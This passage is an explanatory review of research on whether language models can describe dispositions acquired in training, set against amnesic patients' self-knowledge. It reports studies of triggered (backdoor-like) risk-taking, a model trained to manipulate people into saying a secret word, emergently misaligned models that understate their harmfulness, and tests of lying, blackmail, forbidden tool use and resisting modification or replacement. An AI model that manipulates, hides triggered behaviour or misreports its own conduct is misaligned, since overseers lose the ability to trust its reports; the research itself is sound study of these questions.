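Some language models can also describe dispositions they acquired in training they cannot recall. If researchers train a model to choose risky gambles without telling it what the choices have in common, it may describe itself as risk-seeking. The researchers know exactly what the training consisted of. They can also alter the model's internal workings and ask it to describe itself again, which nobody could do with K.C.

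### What training leaves behind

A language model computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts the next piece of an example text, and an algorithm changes every weight slightly to make the correct answer more likely:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

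The gradient shows how much the error would grow if the weight increased slightly, and the learning rate controls how much the weight changes in response. Only the new weights carry over to the next example. In this respect, training resembles keeping a running average of a man's friendly acts.

The comparison with amnesic patients is not perfect, since a model can sometimes recite a passage that appeared often in its training. But reciting a text is different from recalling the occasion of learning it, and the weights contain no dated list of training steps. The model can refer back only to text in its context window, which holds the current conversation. Researchers therefore ask a model about its choices in a new conversation, where it cannot read its earlier choices.

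Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. Researchers often do it with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train while leaving the original weights unchanged.

### From risky choices to "I am risk-seeking"

Jan Betley and colleagues introduced the main experiment in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on choices that either consistently favoured risk or consistently avoided it, then asked the models to describe themselves. The training examples did not label either option as risky, and the later questions included no examples. The models could still report their new tendency, an ability the researchers called behavioural self-awareness.

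Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Google. One choice in the experiment was between a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed one. They then asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, how it thought they had fine-tuned it, and how it would rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. They classified all of its answers as self-aware.

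Another model, fine-tuned to write insecure computer code, described its code correctly in 82% of answers. In a third experiment, a model learned to manipulate people into saying a secret word before the model said it. Its answers fitted the secret word 72% of the time when the word was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring".

A perfect score on the risk questions may not show self-knowledge. Fine-tuning might have made the model more likely to produce the word "risk" in any answer, and then it would choose "risk" over "safety" without knowing anything about itself. Asking the model about other people helps test this. If fine-tuning also led it to describe cautious people as risk-seeking, its answer about itself would be poor evidence of self-knowledge.

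### Reporting preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for much more detail. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make decisions on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. The options always differed in five features, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the researchers randomly gave each feature an importance score between −100 and 100.

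Suppose that Macbeth's score is 80 for quietness and −40 for ceiling height. If flat A is quieter than flat B by half the possible range and has higher ceilings by a quarter of the range, A's advantage is

80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.25 = 30

so Macbeth chooses A. The models saw 50 choices for each character but never saw the scores. Common sense couldn't help them much, because a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

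After fine-tuning each model, the researchers used its new choices to work out how much importance it gave each feature. In separate conversations, they asked it to state the importance scores it was using. The table gives the correlations between the stated scores and those worked out from the models' choices.

| Scores compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned scores and those revealed by the model's choices | .84 | .87 |
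| Scores revealed by its choices and those it reported | .54 | .50 |
| Scores revealed by its choices and those reported by the original model, before fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| Scores revealed by its choices and those it reported after practice at reporting | .74 | .75 |

The original models' near-zero correlations show that the fine-tuned models were not just guessing what most people want. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct scores for half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training may have taught the models to use the scale better. But the other half's scores were random, so the models could only have improved by expressing more of what they had already learned about those characters.

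The benefit extended to 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained. The correlation for these characters rose from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models presumably used common sense to choose, and common sense could also have guided their reports.

The models described how they chose on behalf of Macbeth or another character, which is different from describing a general personality. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, and they accept that learning to make the choices may simply have taught the models to give matching descriptions as a side effect.

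### How small a change is enough

Researchers have tried to find out what fine-tuning changes inside a model to produce these reports. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to shift the model's answers in a particular direction.

A rank-1 adapter is nearly as simple. Part of a layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights. A 4,000 by 4,000 grid has 16 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only one row and one column of 4,000 each, or 8,000 weights. The row turns the input into a single number, and the adapter adds the column, multiplied by that number, to the output. It therefore works like a steering vector whose strength and sign can depend on the text.

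Bozoukov and colleagues compared a large adapter covering every layer with a rank-1 adapter in a single layer. They also tested two steering vectors, one extracted from the rank-1 adapter's effects and one trained directly. The table shows the share of answers they classified as self-aware.

| What the model had learned | Large adapter | Rank-1 adapter | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
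| To take risks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| To write insecure code | .82 | .85 | .76 | .87 |
| To elicit "ring" | .72 | .66 | .64 | .66 |
| To elicit "spring" | .68 | .56 | .53 | .61 |

These scores measure what the models said about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a single vector can change both a model's choices and its self-description. A vector trained only to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky or safe options also changed how the model described itself.

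They also examined what an ordinary adapter had learned from the same choices. It added almost the same vector, apart from differences in strength and sign, at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The ten words that a safety-trained model's vector made most likely included "cautious" and "lowering".

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already had a general representation of caution or risk, which it used for many purposes. The quickest way for training to teach the model the choices was to push its activations towards that representation, which also affected how it answered questions about itself.

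Their explanation fits one of their failures. They trained the model to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the text. The model learned this almost perfectly, even with a steering vector, but could not report that it had a trigger. A general push towards risk might make a model say "I am risky", but would not enable it to say when it was risky. But Betley and colleagues had more success with this task, so the failure may not apply to other models.

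Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for taking risks and writing insecure code pointed in largely unrelated directions. Adding the insecure-code vector produced self-aware answers to the risk questions only about 10% of the time. So the model doesn't describe itself as risk-seeking after just any fine-tuning, which partly answers the worry about the perfect score. The researchers conclude that self-awareness is specific to each task, but their result doesn't rule out a general ability to detect dispositions, because different dispositions would need different vectors even if the model detected them all in the same way.

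### Detecting a disposition or sharing a cause with it

A model that calls itself risk-seeking may have detected something about its own state. Alternatively, a single internal change may have shifted both its choices and its self-description without the model detecting anything. For example, if fine-tuning makes everything connected with risk more prominent, the model will choose risky gambles and also tend to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers.

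In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call the general problem "causal bypassing". When researchers change a model's state and its report changes to match, the intervention may have changed the report by a separate route that doesn't involve the state. Morris and Plunkett quote Betley and colleagues, who acknowledged that the choices and the reports might be "two different effects of the same training data".

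*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that called themselves more harmful after fine-tuning had made them so, and less harmful after further training had reversed the change. This does not settle whether the models detected their dispositions, because we would expect the same reports if each round of training changed behaviour and self-description together.

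### When choices change and reports do not

A model's choices often change without a matching change in its self-description, which makes the two easier to study separately. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, while its score for stating these constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

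In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with the 100 characters on Qwen3, a family of open models, and tested the models at different stages of fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps, the largest model's choices correlated at .82 with the assigned preferences, but its reports correlated at only .25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were .92 and .83. The model learned to choose according to the preferences first and became able to describe how it chose later, without being trained to describe anything.

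The researchers suspected that the model could report its preferences only if it stored them in a layer early enough for later layers to put them into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller, 40-layer model. Its reports were markedly more accurate than when they also trained the later layers.

The researchers then compared 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. For every part of a model's adapter, the researchers estimated how much it contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the average similarity between the two sets of estimates was .34 in the accurate reporters and .08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate reporters relied more on the same parts of the adapter for both tasks. However, the two groups' scores overlapped, and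 all the accurate reporters were built on the model with more prior training, which might explain part of the difference.

Atkinson and colleagues treat a shared cause of a model's choices and descriptions as evidence that its reports are genuine. The shared cause is evidence against the model having learned the two separately, but it does not show that the model detected its own preferences, because a single internal change could have shifted both.

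Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for a shared cause of reported and actual risk-taking in four open models that nobody had fine-tuned to take risks. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks and self-description with two questionnaires. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking personalities changed the self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but never changed behaviour. Vectors made from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had only weak effects on self-reports. Combining the two kinds of vector with opposite signs usually moved a model's reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions.

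This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that one vector can change both a model's choices and its self-description. But the vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues made from choices kept only 7% of their effect on the other gambling task. They may have represented something like "turn over more cards", which is too narrow to make a model call itself a risk-taker. Wang and colleagues trained their vector on many scenarios, and a general push towards risk would have worked in all of them. Fine-tuning may therefore create a link between choice and self-description that is weak or absent in the original model.

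### Can a model detect its own state?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested detection more directly. Lindsey told Claude models, made by his employer Anthropic, that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. On some trials he added a vector representing a concept, such as text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the models almost never reported a thought when he had not injected one.

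Morris and Plunkett argued that a vector for capital letters was very unlikely to make a model say "yes" unless the model had detected a change in its own state, because the vector has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection. A reader of their article objected that the vector might make the model more likely to talk about capital letters, and that saying "yes" would let it do so. Lindsey then changed the question so that a model answering "no" could also talk about a concept of its choice, and reportedly got similar results.

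*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a harder objection. The researchers added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, could tell injections from normal trials, but they often called these prompts injections too. They could not reliably tell injections from manipulated prompts even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third answer, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual. The researchers could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey had used, which might have done better.

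*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found that open models could detect that a concept had been injected without being able to identify it. When they named the wrong concept, it was most often "apple".

Detecting that something is unusual would not help a model recognise a disposition it acquired through fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, a preference for risk is part of the model's normal state, so there may be nothing unusual to detect. The model would also have to identify the disposition, and open models did badly at identification in Lindsey's test.

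Models also do not report every state that affects their behaviour. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported pain barely more than it did in matched control conditions.

Another approach tests whether a model knows more about itself than an observer could learn from its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But the first model may have worked out what it would answer and then described that answer. It would then have used information the second model lacked, but would not have needed to detect a disposition. In a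 study of judgments about language, models' reports matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

A more decisive experiment could combine fine-tuning with the vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues made from choices. Researchers would fine-tune a model to take risks and check that it called itself risk-seeking. They would then add a vector that made it play a gambling task cautiously and ask how it was inclined to play. In ordinary models, such vectors hardly affect self-reports directly. If the model called itself cautious, this would be evidence that its report depended on its current inclination. If it played cautiously but still called itself risk-seeking, its self-description must have come from something else that fine-tuning changed.

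The researchers would have to ask the model about that particular task, because the vector might not affect risk-taking elsewhere. They would also need to check that fine-tuning had not made the vector affect self-descriptions directly, for instance by testing whether the vector changed the model's descriptions of other people.

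## Language models' self-descriptions compared with their behaviour and with the patients

A model trained to take risks can often describe itself as risk-seeking. But nobody chose most of a model's tendencies. For example, a model may give up correct answers about law more readily than correct answers about chemistry. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can report such unchosen tendencies, and found that models mostly describe AI assistants in general, even when asked about themselves.

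### Nine tests of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar used nine behavioural evaluations. Seven covered demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, giving up correct answers when a user objects, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, using forbidden tools, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The other two used a simulated airline where customers wanted the model to break the rules. One measured how often it did so, and the other measured how often it passed the customer to a human.

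Each evaluation contained several situations. In the test of giving up correct answers, each exam subject was one situation, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each. They also asked the model to predict these rates, then correlated its predictions with its behaviour. A high correlation would mean that the model could identify the subjects in which it was most likely to give in. Llama 3.3 70B scored zero because it predicted 0% for every subject, which did not distinguish between them.

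The table gives average correlations for nine models, three of which the researchers ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a description | .16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing its record in other situations | .19 |
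| Another model's answer, after seeing the same record | .28 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | .24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the items | .28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | .35 |
| The average behaviour of the other models, without asking anyone | .53 |

Measured rates are noisy, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. Models given the exact items typically reached only about 27% of the highest correlation this noise allows.

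### Why the question about AI in general matters

The models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about themselves, so the .24 may not reflect even weak self-knowledge. They could have answered both questions by working out how AI assistants usually behave, much as a patient could match his daughter's ratings by describing a typical person.

The researchers also compared each model's answers about itself with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at .27 with the same model's behaviour and at .25 with other models' behaviour. If the answers had drawn on information available only to the model giving them, the same-model correlation should have been clearly higher.

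One objection is that a model asked about AI in general might answer by imagining what it would do itself, especially if the description still addresses it as "you". Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the instructions in the third person and ran this version on the smaller models. Answers about the self correlated with behaviour at .37, and answers about AI in general at .38. There was still no sign that asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour better.

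Another possibility is that there was little for the models to know, because they all behaved alike. The researchers estimated how much of a model's behaviour was specific to it:

specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation possible given the noise. If r were .60 and c were .90, the share would be 1 − (.60/.90)² = .56.

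The share was only about .04 for exam accuracy, because the models found the same subjects hard. It was much larger for demographic bias and the airline tests. But the airline tests are poor evidence, because each correlation used only seven situations and the models saw only the start of a long interaction. The bias test is more informative, because it had 33 situations and the models saw everything that defined each one. The models' answers about themselves and about AI in general both correlated with behaviour at .26, so the models did not do better where there was more to know about themselves.

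After the researchers allowed for the average behaviour of other models, models' answers about themselves still had a correlation of .12 with their behaviour. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or general knowledge about the test items that the average did not capture.

When the models had only a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On exam accuracy, where a high score reflects well on the model, naming the model raised its prediction. This pattern resembles people's tendency to rate themselves above average.

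Larger models didn't do detectably better. On four of the tests, the correlation for direct self-reports was only .02 higher in Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than in six smaller models, with an interval from −.12 to .17, so a modest improvement is still possible. When shown the test items, the larger models predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, so they may understand AI assistants better than the smaller models do without knowing themselves any better.

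### Questionnaires and outside raters

Other researchers have used personality questionnaires. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' self-rated traits were stable but did not consistently predict their behaviour in tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, models rated themselves higher on the statements where their behaviour showed less of the trait.

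Human personality questionnaires may be unsuitable for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, addressed this by writing 300 items about habits such as adding disclaimers and refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and their answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Then 151 people rated the same traits in samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

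Comparing the models' self-ratings with people's ratings of them is the closest equivalent to asking a patient's relatives. The self-ratings correlated at .965 or higher between repeated runs, but at only .09 on average with people's ratings. Each correlation was calculated across 25 models on a single trait, so the .09 should be compared with the .30 to .55 usually found between people's self-ratings and ratings by others who know them, not with profile correlations such as D.B.'s.

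The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40, but the interval ran from −.18 to .70. Self-rated verbosity also had almost no relation to how many words a model wrote (.12). The correlation for guardedness was −.14, even though people rated this trait more reliably than any other. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

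Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. For responsiveness, models' self-ratings correlated at .53 with the ratings from these three models but at .18 with those from people. The difference was barely significant, and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons. But it suggests that language models may share an idea of what a good assistant is like and apply it both to themselves and to each other.

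### Evidence in favour of self-knowledge

Language models' self-descriptions match their behaviour best when the questions are about a particular behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a Big Five questionnaire with questions about what a model intended to do in a specific task, or how it felt about doing it. For example, they asked whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed .20.

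Eleven models were tested. The table gives the correlation between their specific self-reports and their behaviour, first when both came from the same conversation and then when they came from separate ones.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Giving in to social pressure | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk in a card game | .22 | .12 |

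The Big Five traits predicted almost nothing in either case. Results from separate conversations are more relevant to the comparison with amnesia, because a model that can still read its earlier answers may simply be acting consistently with them. This seems to have happened with social pressure. When the researchers moved the questionnaire to another conversation, the models' behaviour no longer correlated with their behaviour when the questionnaire was in the same conversation (−.02).

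The result for honesty suggests that models can sometimes report a tendency without seeing their earlier answers. But when the tasks were pooled, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations. The researchers also gave each model 54 combinations of settings and instructions, and used the same ones in both conversations. The correlation shows that combinations that changed the self-report also changed the behaviour, but an instruction could have affected each separately, without the model detecting its own tendency.

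A fourth task tested implicit bias by having models sort words into categories. Models reported a stronger intention to avoid bias under the conditions in which they showed more of it. The correlation between self-report and behaviour was −.59 when both came from the same conversation and −.66 when they came from separate ones. An observer could still use these self-reports to predict a model's behaviour, but would have to expect more bias when the model reported a stronger intention to avoid it.

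### Why trained dispositions may be easier to report

These mostly poor results seem to conflict with the experiments in which models correctly described their risk-taking or insecure coding. One explanation is that fine-tuning gives a model a strong, narrow tendency, because every example rewards the same sort of choice. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single steering vector was enough to produce the matching self-description. A model's ordinary tendencies, such as giving up more easily on questions about law, come from many kinds of training text and may not correspond to any single change inside the model.

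Blandfort and Pawar similarly suggest that when a model answers one question, its activations contain information about that answer, but perhaps nothing about how often it would behave that way across hundreds of situations. That rate depends on how the model's weights would shape its response in each situation.

However, strength and narrowness can't explain all the results. Plunkett and colleagues' models could partly report their random preferences for 100 characters, which amounted to 500 separate importance scores rather than one strong trait. In both kinds of experiment, the training examples followed a consistent rule, so consistency may matter more than strength.

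The tests also measure different things. A model that calls itself risk-seeking is describing its overall level of risk-taking, while Blandfort and Pawar's correlations depend only on whether a model knows which situations bring out a behaviour. A man can know that he has a short temper without knowing whether he is worse at home or at work. This difference is only part of the explanation, because the models also got the level wrong. From descriptions alone, they underestimated their rate of misbehaviour by an average of 19 percentage points.

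A combined experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could pick exam subjects at random, fine-tune a model to give up correct answers in those subjects, and ask it to predict how often it would do so in each subject. Success would show that models can report a detailed pattern when training has been consistent. The researchers should also ask the model for the same predictions about AI assistants in general. If it now predicted that all assistants gave in on the same subjects, it would have learned about the subjects rather than about itself.

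### New self, old self or ordinary assistant

Researchers can also use fine-tuning to test whether a model's self-description changes with its behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* describes three sizes of GPT-4.1 that became broadly harmful after training on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. After further training on the correct answers, the models' average harmfulness fell from .71 to .43, and their ratings of their own harmfulness fell from .62 to .14, both on scales from 0 to 1.

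The largest model improved from .80 to .18. Judging from the averages, the two smaller models improved only from about .67 to .56, although their self-ratings also improved. So after the first round of training, the models described their new behaviour, but after the second, the smaller models seemed to describe themselves as better than they were.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers scored harmfulness. They collected ten replies to each prompt and kept only the worst. If a model gives a harmful reply 7% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52%. Such a model could reasonably call itself mostly harmless and still get a bad score.

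Even if the gap is real, the smaller models could have been describing either their former selves or AI assistants in general. They were ordinary, harmless assistants before the experiment, so "harmless" fits both. Researchers could distinguish the two by training a model to give extremely short replies and then training it to give extremely long ones. If it then called its replies very short, it would be describing its old self, whereas if it called them medium-length, it would probably be describing an ordinary assistant.

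Blandfort and Pawar examined updating by training four models to predict themselves. They used yes-or-no questions from 151 categories and measured how much more often each model endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This gap differs a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants helps little in predicting it. During training, a model saw several sample questions and had to state how many of 100 similar ones it would answer "yes". The correct answer was its own measured rate.

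Training a model on its own record also changed its behaviour, so the researchers measured the behaviour again. They tested predictions on 40 categories left out of the training.

| Model | Original model's predictions and its behaviour | Trained model's predictions and its new behaviour | Trained model's predictions and its old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | .27 |
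| Gemma 4 31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | .05 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | .12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | .04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour. Gemma's and DeepSeek's behaviour hardly changed, so their predictions fitted the old and new behaviour equally well. Qwen's predictions fitted its old behaviour better, as expected, since the training answers came from the model before it changed.

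Llama is the important case because its behaviour changed most. Blandfort and Pawar write that its self-description partly matched its old behaviour, but their table shows a higher correlation with its new behaviour. They also report measuring the new behaviour with fewer questions, which should have lowered that correlation. The two figures may be swapped in the table, so Llama's result is best left out until someone checks it.

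The models also learned only a narrow skill. In another version, the researchers trained models to predict features of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%. But the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour in the main tests only rose from .18 to .19, so learning to predict single replies did not help it describe how it usually behaves.

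There is evidence for all three possibilities. Models can describe a new disposition, but Atkinson and colleagues found that these descriptions may become accurate only some time after the models' choices have changed. A model trained on its own record may still describe the behaviour in that record after its behaviour has changed. For tendencies that models weren't trained to have or report, they mostly describe an ordinary assistant.

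### How far the comparison with amnesia holds

The patients had lived through the experiences that shaped them, even if they could no longer recall those experiences. D.B. had 78 years of his own behaviour on which to base his opinion of himself. A model learns first from text that people wrote, and Blandfort and Pawar note that nothing in its usual training rewards it for keeping track of its own tendencies. It may never have formed a summary of its behaviour that could remain after the evidence for it was lost.

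Anterograde amnesia seems a better match, since a model's weights normally stay the same after training and it carries nothing from one conversation to the next. However, K.R.'s difficulty was that her personality kept changing after she had stopped learning. A model with fixed weights also has fixed underlying dispositions, so no such change occurs. Researchers change a model's dispositions by training it, which can change its self-description at the same time, whereas K.R.'s disease could change her behaviour without her learning anything.

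Text about AI in the training data resembles what K.C.'s family may have told him about his new personality. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) shows that fine-tuning models on statements about what they were changed the preferences they stated about being modified or replaced, even when the statements mentioned no preferences or goals. The study did not test whether the models' behaviour changed outside these scenarios. K.C.'s family knew him, whereas most text about AI assistants describes earlier models, so a new model that relies on it is inferring its own character from descriptions of its predecessors.

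A language model may take on a new personality for the length of a conversation when asked, which people do not usually do. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) used this to check what models' self-descriptions contain. Ten models chose between pairs of options, such as a rounded or an exact figure for a headline, and described themselves. The researchers then gave each description to a different model as instructions and measured how closely that model's choices over 110 pairs matched those of the model that wrote the description.

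On a scale where 1 means identical choices, a model scored .98 against its own earlier choices and about .89 against those of other models. Giving a model another model's self-description did not raise its score against that model on average. Giving it a list of the other model's actual answers raised the score to about .96, so it could copy preferences when it had the right information.

Self-descriptions worked much better when the researchers had given the first model a set of preferences to adopt. Its description then improved the match by .185, almost as much as the researchers' own instructions (.198). But the model could read those instructions when it described itself, so it might only have paraphrased them. The assigned preferences were also more unusual, which left more room for improvement. A description that didn't improve the match could still be true, since a model might value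 honesty without that determining how it writes a headline.

When Kocielnik and colleagues gave models short biographies of characters to play, the models' self-reports became more consistent between conversations but matched their behaviour no better. Babu and colleagues' results may differ because their instructions stated preferences directly, whereas a biography leaves the model to work out how such a person would gamble or respond to pressure.

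A forgetful person can keep a diary, and developers can give a model stored notes. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that such notes would help a model predict its own behaviour, but no more than they would help another model reading them. They had six models read their own and one another's behavioural records. The models' predictions from these records correlated with actual behaviour at .24 for themselves and .25 for other models. A model reading its own record therefore seems to learn about itself as an outsider would, like the patient who learns about himself from the report on bed 12.

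No one has known a model for decades, as a patient's daughter has known the patient. Contreras's raters were strangers, and there was a median of only 37 ratings per model. In other ways, researchers can check a model's self-description better than a patient's. They can put the model in the same situation hundreds of times and observe what it does, instead of asking someone's opinion. They can also keep a copy of the old model and test it again, whereas K.R.'s family had to rely on memory.

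### The closest patient for each result

| What the model does | Closest patient | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a disposition that researchers have just trained | K.C., who described his new, quieter personality | K.C. had more than ten years in which to learn about the change |
| Describes itself much as it describes AI in general | R.J., who described his parents and brother as nearly the same person | R.J. described himself more distinctively |
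| Calls itself harmless after retraining, while still behaving badly | K.R. and the seven patients in *Who Are You?*, whose self-ratings fitted the past | The model may be describing an ordinary assistant, not its past |
| Reports its honesty accurately in a separate conversation | D.B., who rated himself accurately although he forgot things within moments | Matched instructions may have shaped both the model's report and its behaviour |
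| Describes a character it has been told to adopt | None | The model can read the instructions while it answers |

The first comparison may be where models are most useful for understanding people. Juskenaite and colleagues proposed an early test that researchers can run on a model immediately after fine-tuning. But a model's success would mean less than a patient's, because training may alter a model's self-description directly, whereas an injury is much less likely to give a patient an accurate new view of himself by accident.

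No patient closely matches the models on ordinary tendencies. D.B. knew his own personality better than his daughter's, whereas the models had almost no advantage in predicting themselves. J.S. had also lost that advantage, but his answers about himself changed from one session to the next, while the models' answers were stable. The nearest equivalent would be a patient who always described himself the same way, but whose description fitted his neighbours just as well.
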